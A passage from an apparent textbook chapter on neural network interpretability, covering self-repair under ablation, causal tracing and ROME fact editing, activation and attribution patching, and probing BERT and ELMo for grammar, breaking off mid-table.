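In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the backup heads compensate when the name movers are removed. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backups' outputs at their normal values, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response had been preserving part of it. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times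 as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

The name movers write the answer whenever the model runs normally, but a researcher who saw only the 5% drop might conclude that they hardly matter.

### How much later layers compensate

This behaviour also occurs outside sentences about Mary and John. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They compared each layer's *direct effect* and *total effect* on the score of the model's top answer. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to that score, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much the score changes when later layers can respond to the removal.

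For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later parts of the network restored about 70% of the lost score. Some of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before, and the rest came from MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's score and now lowered it less.

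In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for the same effect when removing single heads on ordinary text. They defined *self-repair* as a head's direct effect on the score of the right token minus the drop in that score when the head is removed. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, especially in later layers.

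Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes removing a head that had been supporting the correct token raised that token's score. So researchers can't apply a standard correction to ablation results. Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about what this means for finding circuits. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate would often leave them at the top of the ranking, though underestimates are more of a problem for borderline heads.

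### What causes the compensation

Wang and colleagues suspected that the effect came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages the network to develop backup components. However, McGrath and colleagues found the effect in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be necessary for it.

Some of the compensation is just rescaling. Before a transformer computes its scores, it divides the final residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Suppose a head contributes 2 of the 10 points in a score, and removing it shrinks the stream to 90% of its former size. The remaining 8 becomes 8 / 0.9 = 8.9, so the score falls by 1.1 instead of 2, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, but warn that the figure is rough. Zeroing changes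 the stream's size more than other replacements do, which is another reason to avoid it.

Another cause is that some components partly cancel what earlier ones write. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component that adds x to a score, and a later one that subtracts 0.7x in response. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3x instead of x. They found small groups of neurons that work this way, though the neurons differed between prompts. In the name-completion task, the two negative name movers similarly attend less to the name once the name movers stop writing it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in that task to these two heads. The backup heads instead attend to the name more.

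Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that all of this has one explanation. In four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the model's judgement of whether a statement was true. They moved these neurons in steps from their normal activation towards their activation on a matched statement with the opposite truth value. They then measured how much each later unit r supported the right verdict:

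E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here λ is 1 at the normal activation, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the activation for the opposite statement. The slope γ_r measures how unit r depends on the signal from the main neurons. If γ_r is negative, r supports the verdict more as that signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call r a *counterweight*. Of the 81 later units that the main neurons could affect, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the results fairly well at two values in between.

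The counterweights seem to depend on the main neurons in the same way all the time, because a component that switched on only after damage would not produce a straight line. Ablation merely exposes this dependence. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten testable heads on the name task followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. This fits Gong and colleagues' finding that the backups already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, and that their contribution grew as more of the name movers were removed.

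The scale also shows what is wrong with zeroing. If a main neuron's activation is 10 on a true statement and 9 on its false counterpart, the midpoint is 9.5. Zero lies 19 times as far from the midpoint as 9 does, so λ is −19. Zeroing therefore supplies an extreme version of the evidence that the statement is false, rather than removing the neuron's evidence that it is true.

It is too early to accept this as the whole explanation. Outside GPT-2, the evidence covers one task and a single answer token, and the later units all had outputs that could be read as words related to truth or falsity. The straight line also holds only for λ between −1 and 1. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in their checks, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate. But the two figures come from different interventions, and swapping one activation for another does not necessarily shrink the residual stream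 the way removing a head does.

### Two units that can replace each other

Suppose two redundant units, h1 and h2, both have an activation of 1, and the output is max(h1, h2), the larger of the two. Setting either unit to zero leaves the output at 1 because the other is still active, so the output falls to 0 only when both are set to zero.

The *Shapley value*, also covered in the discussion of saliency maps, gives both units credit by averaging each one's effect over every order of removal. In either order, removing the first unit has an effect of 0 and removing the second has an effect of 1, so each unit gets a Shapley value of ½.

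The Shapley value does not show how the units work together, however. Two other ways of combining them give the same result.

| Output | Loss without h1 | Loss without h2 | Loss without both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(h1, h2) | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| (h1 + h2) / 2 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| min(h1, h2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |

In the first row either unit alone is enough, in the second each supplies half of the output, and in the third both are necessary. Removing the units separately and together distinguishes these cases, but the Shapley value alone does not. The Shapley value also takes too much computation to calculate exactly for GPT-2 Small, whose 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ possible combinations, so researchers have to estimate it from a sample.

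Real backups are often weaker than the units they replace. If h1 is 1 and h2 is 0.8, removing h1 lowers max(h1, h2) by 0.2, while removing h2 doesn't change it. The gradient with respect to h2 is also zero, so in the intact network h2 looks exactly like a unit whose output is never used. Gong and colleagues proved that no score based only on a unit's activation, gradient and individual ablation in the intact network can reliably tell a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant unit.

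One way to find backup units is to measure each unit's effect before and after removing the main units, then rank the units by how much their effect grows. The effect of h2 grows from 0 to 0.8. In GPT-2 Small, this ranking placed a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score from the intact model. The backups no longer stood out when other sets of three heads were removed, even though this did similar damage.

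The method requires knowing which units to remove first, and its results appear weaker outside the known backups. Across 12 tests involving four kinds of mechanism, its ranking agreed with a separate measure of compensation in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123.

### What to conclude from a large effect or none

What a large effect shows depends on the replacement value. If zeroing a unit ruins the output, later layers need a nonzero value there, but that value might be the same for every input. Zeroing the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B ruined its output, for example, but setting them to their averages did no harm. If even the best constant damages the output, the output depends on how the unit varies between inputs. Identifying what information that variation carries requires a more specific comparison. For example, the bed filter's effect on bedrooms and youth hostels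 is much better evidence of its role than its effect on overall accuracy.

Finding no effect is harder to interpret. The measure may be too coarse, as overall accuracy was for the bed filter, or the ablation may have failed to remove the information. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an attempt to delete a language model's representation of truth. After the ablation at layer 24, a probe could still recover the information with scores between 0.91 and 1.00, so the researchers drew no conclusion about whether the model used it.

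Other units may carry the same information as the one removed. In the language model studied in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), switching off a single unit that distinguished function words from content words changed predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount. The paper's explanation is that training spread the distinction over many units, and it recommends removing the whole direction from all of them at once.

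If removing a unit has no effect on a sensitive measure, and a probe confirms that the information is gone, the network doesn't need that unit for the inputs tested. It may still use the unit when the unit is present, as GPT-2 Small does with its name mover heads.

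## Causal tracing and the editing of facts

Ablation removes a unit from a working network and measures the damage. In *causal tracing*, the researcher instead corrupts the input until the model loses a fact, then restores one activation at a time to see which ones recover the answer. Meng, Bau and colleagues used this method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to argue that language models store facts in their middle MLP layers. They then rewrote facts by changing the weights of a single layer. The edits worked well, and for a while this looked like good evidence that tracing had found where the facts were stored.

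### Restoring one activation at a time

GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Meng and colleagues traced facts like this one in three steps:

1. Run the model normally and save the residual stream at every token and layer.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's embeddings, and "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
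3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token and one layer put back the saved stream. Let the model continue from there and record the probability of "Seattle". Do this for each token and layer in turn.

The effect of a restored state is

P(right answer, noisy run with the state restored) − P(right answer, noisy run)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the stream at the last token of the subject in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, a little under half of the loss. Restoring it in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, as expected, since the model is about to produce its answer there.

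The peak occurs in the middle layers because the stream at the last token of the subject has collected information about the whole name by then. The tokeniser splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le", so that last token is only "le". Restoring the stream there in an early layer has little effect, because the other pieces of the name are still noisy. Restoring it in a late layer probably comes too late, because attention heads have already copied the information to the end of the prompt. The restored stream also contains everything that earlier layers added to it, so a peak at layer 15 does not mean that layer 15 itself added the information.

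Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLP and attention layers separately. At the last subject token, the effect of the MLP layers peaked at 6.6 percentage points and that of the attention layers at 1.6. They also restored the residual stream while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs fixed produced no such pattern. This is good evidence that the answer depends on how the middle MLP layers process the subject's name.

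"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" hypothesizes that the middle MLP layers recall properties of the prompt's subject, and that attention then carries the relevant property to the end of the prompt. It also conjectures that any one of these layers could store a given fact equally well.

### Writing a new fact into one layer

Meng and colleagues developed *rank-one model editing*, or ROME, to test the hypothesis. It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP layer, W, as a memory that turns a key k into a value Wk. This differs slightly from the view behind knowledge neurons, because the key is the whole list of neuron activations rather than the weights of one neuron.

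The key for the Space Needle, k\*, is the average of the layer's neuron activations at the last subject token, over several texts that end with "Space Needle". To move the Space Needle to Paris, a gradient search finds a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it, while keeping the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" roughly the same. The new matrix is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

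Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

where C describes the keys that occur in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*, so the layer now returns the new value for the Space Needle. The change is "rank-one" because it is a single column of numbers times a single row.

The matrix C limits the damage to other facts. Suppose a key has two numbers and k\* is (1, 1). Suppose also that the first number is usually much larger in ordinary text, so that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k\* is (0.01, 1), and an unrelated text with the key (1, 0) receives 0.01/1.01 of the change, or about 1%. Without C, it would receive half.

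Meng and colleagues tested the edits on false statements to which the model initially assigned a low probability. The table gives some results for GPT-2 XL. The first two columns show how often the model assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one. The third shows how often it kept the right answer for similar subjects that the edit should not affect.

| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
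|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but it still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy. The edits work in only one direction. Changing the location the model gives for the Space Needle does not change its answer about Seattle's iconic landmark. Changing that answer takes a second edit.

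Edits also worked best, on average, at the last subject token and in the middle layers, and generalisation to paraphrases peaked at layer 18. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that tracing had found where the model stores facts.

### Activation patching and its gradient estimate

Causal tracing is one form of activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend a form that swaps the subject for a similar one instead of adding noise. The researcher might patch activations from a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", into a run on a corrupted one, "The Colosseum is in". If D is the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome", then

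effect = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted)

If D is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one, a patch that brings it to 0 has an effect of 0.5.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching misses components that register the kind of answer the prompt requires, because the two prompts differ only in the subject.

The direction of patching also matters. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run identifies activations that are sufficient to restore the answer, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run identifies those that are necessary for it. If two attention heads are redundant, corrupting one leaves the answer unchanged, but restoring one in a corrupted run can recover it.

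Testing every unit this way takes a separate run for each. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has about 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. *Attribution patching*, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced, estimates all the effects at once:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

Here a is the unit's activation in the run being changed, a′ is its activation in the other run, and m is the measure of the output. This calculation distinguished h1 from h3 in the toy network. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many units there are.

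Kramár and colleagues describe two situations in which the estimate misses important units. One is saturation. Suppose a head gives 99.8% of its attention to one token, and the patch would reduce that to 0.2%. The attention function is almost flat at 99.8%, so the gradient predicts a fall of only about 3 percentage points. Recomputing the attention weights exactly, and using gradients only for the rest of the network, corrects this.

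The other problem is cancellation between a unit's direct and indirect effects. If a unit directly raises a score by 10 and indirectly lowers it by 9, its total effect is 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by repeating the estimate, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time.

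Attribution patching can produce large errors even for the most important components. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared estimated and true effects for the five components with the largest true effects on each task. The average error was 15–22% of the range of true effects when models completed names and 42–69% when they completed facts. Most of the error came from how later parts of the network responded to the change, and the curvature at the patched component was almost useless for predicting the error.

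Their correction adds a term for how the gradient changes from a to a′. In Llama-3.1-8B, a five-step version cut the error on names from 19.8% to 3.5%, but on facts only from 53.2% to 48.7%. The corruption may be part of the difficulty, since replacing a token with a random one, as in the factual prompts, is harsher than swapping two names. Even so, an attribution patching score for a fact is at best a reason to run the real patch. Kramár and colleagues recommend using the method to choose candidates, then patching them one by one.

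### How the location moves

Zhang and Nanda repeated the search for facts in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts, corrupting the subject either with noise or by swapping in a different subject. The MLP effects at the last subject token had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely noticeable with a swapped subject. It was two to five times as high with noise as with a swapped subject, depending on how many neighbouring layers they restored together.

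The choice of output measure changed which token seemed to matter. The table shows the ratio of the summed effects at the last subject token to those at the subject's middle tokens, so a ratio above 1 means the last token had more effect.

| Corruption | Probability of the right answer | Difference between the two answers' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

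When noise is added to the subject, the last subject token appears more important than the middle ones by one measure and less important by the other. This weakens the claim that recall happens specifically at the last subject token.

Restoring three, five or ten neighbouring MLP layers at once also made the peaks higher. With the original settings of noise and probability, they were 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the layers' separate effects. Restoring a single MLP layer gave only a weak peak, at layer 15. The layers may work together, or restoring them all may keep noise from re-entering between them. In either case, the result applies to the group of layers rather than to any one of them.

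Zhang and Nanda prefer swaps because noise can push the model into states that did not occur in training. In the name-completion task, the name mover heads normally gave 58% of their attention to the right name. After a swap, they attended just as strongly to the other name, as they should. After noise, they gave 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the heads that normally direct them returned their attention to the right name after a swap but not after noise. These findings don't make the noise results wrong, and in some arithmetic tasks swaps gave the sharper peak.

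The layer that causal tracing identifies also depends on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with "is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with "remains the most iconic structure in". All three layers are in the same broad region of the model, but a method that edits one layer needs a more precise location.

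### Tracing scores and editing success

Meng and colleagues compared tracing with editing by averaging over many facts. If tracing finds where a particular fact is stored, it should predict how well editing that fact works at each layer. Peter Hase and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, completes correctly. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that the leading methods edited.

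For each fact, they applied ROME separately at nine layers from the first to the last and measured how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability each edit achieved:

rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

They compared this with the tracing effect at the same layer, expressed as the share of the lost probability that restoring the MLP outputs there returned. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, so facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to overwrite there. At most other layers it was close to zero. Regressions over all the layers gave the following results:

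| Information used to predict the rewrite score | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer the edit changed | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Someone who already knows which layer an edit will change therefore learns almost nothing more from tracing the fact.

ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so much of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure of edits at the last layer. This may have left little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found the same result for paraphrases, for effects on similar subjects, and when they located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them. When they tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. This left far more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added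 more than 3.2 percentage points.

The largest gains came from fine-tuning the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which made editing resemble tracing. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by its tracing score.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so if five layers each add 1 to the score for "Seattle", an edit to another layer that adds 10 to the score for "Paris" will change the answer without modifying those five. ROME searches for a value with this kind of effect. The explanation also fits Meng's conjecture that any middle layer could hold a fact. If so, a layer's ability to store a new fact is weak evidence of where training stored the old one.

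The main defence of tracing comes from Hase and colleagues themselves. Tracing looks for where activations carry information about a fact during a run, while editing requires finding which weights are best to change to alter the answer, and these can be different places. Tracing can therefore be informative about how a model recalls facts without being a guide to which layers to edit. Hase and colleagues also note that tracing did help direct attention to MLP layers and the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. This defence is fair, but accepting it means giving up Meng's argument that a successful edit confirms that tracing found where the fact is stored.

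### Edits at randomly chosen heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked the same question about a broader behaviour, truthfulness. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Following earlier work, they trained a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.

They first edited these heads by adding the difference between their average activations on true and false answers. This made the model's answers more truthful, while the same edit at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. By the usual standards, this would be strong evidence that the selected heads were special.

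Wang and Veitch then replaced the simple edit with a trained one. They used pairs of true and false answers to learn the best vector to add at the chosen heads and how strongly to add it on each input. At the 16 selected heads, this worked about as well as training without any restriction on which heads to change, but it often worked just as well at the random heads that had failed before. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five each matched the unrestricted result, although none of those five had an accurate probe.

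So the earlier difference came largely from the quality of the edits. The simple edit used the same activation statistics that had selected the heads, which gave those heads an advantage. The selected heads still had a small lead on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to rank answers it is given.

The study did not use causal tracing or edit single facts, so it does not directly test Meng's claim. It does show that a successful edit proves little when the edit itself was trained. The training pairs contain information about what a truthful answer looks like, and many heads can pass that information on to the rest of the network.

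### Does knowing the location help?

Recent results on editing are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found close agreement between tracing and editing in one model and much weaker agreement in another, and it chose its editing layers by measuring editing success directly. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared layers chosen by tracing with the last three layers of Gemma3, a model that handles images and text. Tracing raised the success rate of edits from 94.8% to 95.2% and one measure of generalisation from 70.9% to 75.0%. But the last layers are a weak comparison, because the last layer was the only place where ROME did badly in GPT-J, and a fixed choice of middle layers would have been a harder test.

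Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a model rather than replace it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, describes controlled experiments in which changing randomly selected regions of a model worked as well as changing regions chosen for their supposed role in storing the knowledge. Location might have been expected to matter more in unlearning than in editing, because a fact that is overridden from elsewhere in the model may still be recoverable.

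Such results could mean either that location is unimportant or that the methods found the wrong location. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, addressed this by deciding in advance where the knowledge would go. They trained language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, such as phone numbers and email addresses. They divided the people into six groups, three for the model to forget and three for it to keep, and let the text about each group change only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights.

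Existing unlearning methods stopped the models from revealing the details, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could recover the information. When Boglioni and colleagues gave a simple gradient method the true locations of the details, it erased them well and the erasure resisted the attacks, which suggests that accurate localization can help a great deal.

The experiment favours targeted erasure, though, because its design put the details to forget and the details to keep in separate weights. In an ordinary model, the same weights may store both. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tested how much such sharing matters by varying only the model and keeping the data and unlearning algorithms fixed. With all three algorithms, models with less entangled representations balanced forgetting and retaining better.

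## Probing BERT for grammar

Unlike ablation, patching and editing, probing does not change the network. In the late 2010s, researchers trained many probes on BERT and similar language models to look for grammatical information, and found a great deal of it. Most of the argument since then has been about what a probe's accuracy means.

### How a probe works

Part of speech is the usual example. "Love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love music", so a probe can get both right only if the vector for "love" contains something about the rest of the sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a probe of this kind for ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT:

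1. They froze ELMo's weights, so that training the probe could not change the network.
2. They ran ELMo on 39,832 sentences in which annotators had given each word one of 45 tags, and saved the vector h that one layer produced for each word.
3. They trained a linear classifier to predict the tag from h. It computes a score for every tag, Ah + b, and turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only A and b.
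4. They tested the classifier on sentences it had not seen.

The probe got 97.2% of the tags right.

The main argument for using a linear probe is that the next layer could read the property just as easily, because a neuron in an MLP layer also starts by taking a weighted sum of the residual stream. A probe with hidden layers may carry out computations that the network never performs. However, the argument only shows that a later layer could read the property, not that it does, and a linear probe will miss anything the network stores in a more complicated form.

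### Random labels

A probe might get 97.2% because ELMo represents parts of speech, or because ELMo's vectors identify the word and the probe has memorised which words are nouns. Hewitt and Liang tested for this with *control tasks*. They gave each word in the vocabulary a tag at random, which it kept wherever it appeared. "Dog" might always count as a preposition, for example. ELMo cannot have learnt these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones. (It has nothing to do with the class selectivity of neurons.)

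| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and more than 20 points on the meaningless one, so its slightly higher accuracy is no reason to think it found more grammar. Dropout, the usual way of limiting such probes, did not reliably help. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the probe with a hidden layer did better with random rules (93.0%) than with real grammar (92.3%). It also beat the simplest probe on real grammar by about three points, so a simple probe may miss some of the information about sentence structure in ELMo.

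Control tasks have problems of their own. If a vector identifies the word, a probe can recover any labelling of words from it, including a random one. The linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags at ELMo's first layer but only 65.2% at the second. The probe was of the same kind both times, so the score must depend partly on how clearly each layer identifies the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) came to a similar view after its own probe, which prompts the model, scored 74.48% on random tags. That probe ranked worst in the comparison by selectivity, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

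Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, also objected to penalising memorisation, since knowing a language includes remembering a lot about individual words. A control task also gives "love" the same tag everywhere, so a lookup table can solve it, whereas real tagging requires context. These are fair objections to using selectivity to rank layers, but they do less to defend the large probe, which could have reached its accuracy by memorising much more than the linear one. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends weighing accuracy and complexity together, because either measure is easy to game on its own.

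A control also has to match the shortcut a probe could take, which is not always word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, beat that control.

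The quality of the probe can also distort the search for individual neurons. Researchers often use a probe to rank neurons, then judge the ranking by the same probe's accuracy on the top few. Antverg and Belinkov separated the effect of the ranking from that of the probe by giving each probe the other's rankings. In some of their 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer, one probe did better with neurons ranked from worst to best than the other did with its own best-first ranking. High accuracy from ten neurons may therefore depend more on the probe than on which neurons were chosen.

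### How much effort the probe needs

A probe's accuracy doesn't measure how hard it is to extract information from a network's activations. Voita and Titov (2020) measure this in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* by imagining that Alice has to send Bob the tags for a set of words. Both have the network's activations, and the fewer bits Alice needs to send, the easier it is to predict the tags from the activations.

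In the version that is easier to run, Alice sends the tags in blocks. She sends the first block without any help, both of them train the same probe on it, and she uses that probe to compress the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far. With K possible tags and t₁ words in the first block, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(correct tag)

where the sum runs over all the later words, and p is the probability from the probe trained on the blocks before.

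Suppose there are 1,000 words and two possible tags, and the tags for the first block of 100 words take 100 bits to encode. If a probe trained on that block gives the correct tag a probability of 0.9 for each remaining word, each of those tags takes 0.15 bits and the total is about 237 bits. If the probability is only 0.6, each takes 0.74 bits and the total is about 763. A probe that reaches high accuracy only after seeing most of the data needs more bits for the early blocks.

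Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. Layer 0 gives each word a vector that does not depend on its context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took nearly twice as many bits to encode. When Voita and Titov varied the probe's size and depth, accuracy at this layer was higher for the random tags in eight of ten settings, but the code was always shorter for the real tags. Code length also distinguished layers 1 and 2, whose ranking by accuracy changed with the random seed.

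Another version of the code counts the bits needed to describe the probe and removes neurons the probe doesn't need. At layer 1, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 neurons in its two hidden layers, while the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260. The two versions gave similar results, although one measures effort by the amount of data and the other by the size of the probe. This agreement makes code length a better basis than accuracy for comparing layers.

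### The sentence already contains the grammar

Pimentel and colleagues raised a more basic difficulty. If "encoding" means containing information, then probing BERT for grammar has a known answer. The *mutual information* I(T; R) is the number of bits by which knowing R reduces our uncertainty about T. Let T be a word's tag and S the sentence. Processing cannot add information about T, so BERT's vectors contain no more of it than S does. If BERT gives every word in every sentence a different vector, which is almost certain when the vectors consist of real numbers, then the sentence is recoverable from the vectors, and they cannot contain less either:

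I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; S)

The two quantities are therefore equal, as they would be for nearly any network that keeps its inputs distinct, however little grammar it had learnt. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers estimating this information should use the most accurate probe available, however complex, because a weaker one will underestimate it.

They then trained large probes on a multilingual BERT in eleven languages and compared it with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.39 bits given the fastText vector and 0.23 given BERT's, so context removed only another 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. BERT did better than fastText in just five of the languages. For grammatical relations between words, where context matters more, it did better in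 all eleven, but by 12% at most.

In Turkish, BERT appeared to contain less information about part of speech than fastText, leaving 0.36 bits of uncertainty compared with 0.23. In theory, BERT must contain at least as much, because its vector determines the word and therefore the fastText vector. The information was present in BERT's vectors, but the probes had too little data to learn how to extract it.

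So "encoded" has to mean something like "easy to extract", and anyone who claims that a layer encodes part of speech needs to specify the kind of probe and the amount of training. Pimentel and colleagues accept this reading and ask for a rigorous definition of ease, but don't offer one. Code length is one possible measure. The theorem also strengthens the case for linear probes, because a linear probe tests whether the information is in a form that the next layer can use directly.

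### Grammar that the task does not need

A network may not use information that a probe can easily extract from it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one version only on pairs of past-tense sentences, so knowing the tense could not help with the task, and another on the same number of ordinary pairs. They then probed both versions for tense, training and testing the probe on different verbs so that it could not rely on memorised words.

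In a network that averages its vectors over the sentence, the probe identified the tense 82.8% of the time when the network had been trained only on the past tense, and 82.9% after ordinary training. Chance was 50%. Results were similar for the number of the subject and of the object. Much of the information came from the networks' starting word vectors, which other researchers had trained on large amounts of text. With random starting vectors, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, but was still about the same whether or not the task could involve tense.

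They got the same result on an artificial task, in which a network judged whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, which had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in networks with shorter vectors. Training may not push a network with spare capacity to discard information that the task doesn't require.

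None of these networks was a transformer, but a later experiment found something similar in one. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, trained a transformer on two arithmetic tasks. Each input contained three numbers. Both tasks used the first number, but only one used the second and only the other used the third. A non-linear probe could recover the number that the current task did not use, but a linear probe generally could not. This result favours linear probes, at least in a small network with such clearly defined tasks.

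### Removing a property from BERT

To find out whether a model uses a property, one can erase it from the activations. This is the idea of Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*. They used *iterative null-space projection*, which starts from an ordinary linear probe. In the simplest case, the probe reads the property along one direction w of length 1. The method subtracts the part of each activation vector that lies along w:

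h′ = h − (w · h)w

That probe now gives the same output for every word. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so the researchers kept training new probes and removing their directions until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

They did this to BERT's final vectors, which have 768 numbers each, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Deleting hundreds of directions could make BERT's predictions worse whatever those directions contain, so they also tested deleting the same number of random directions. In the experiment below, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and it was right about 94% of the time before any directions were deleted.

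| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Words right, property removed | Words right, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
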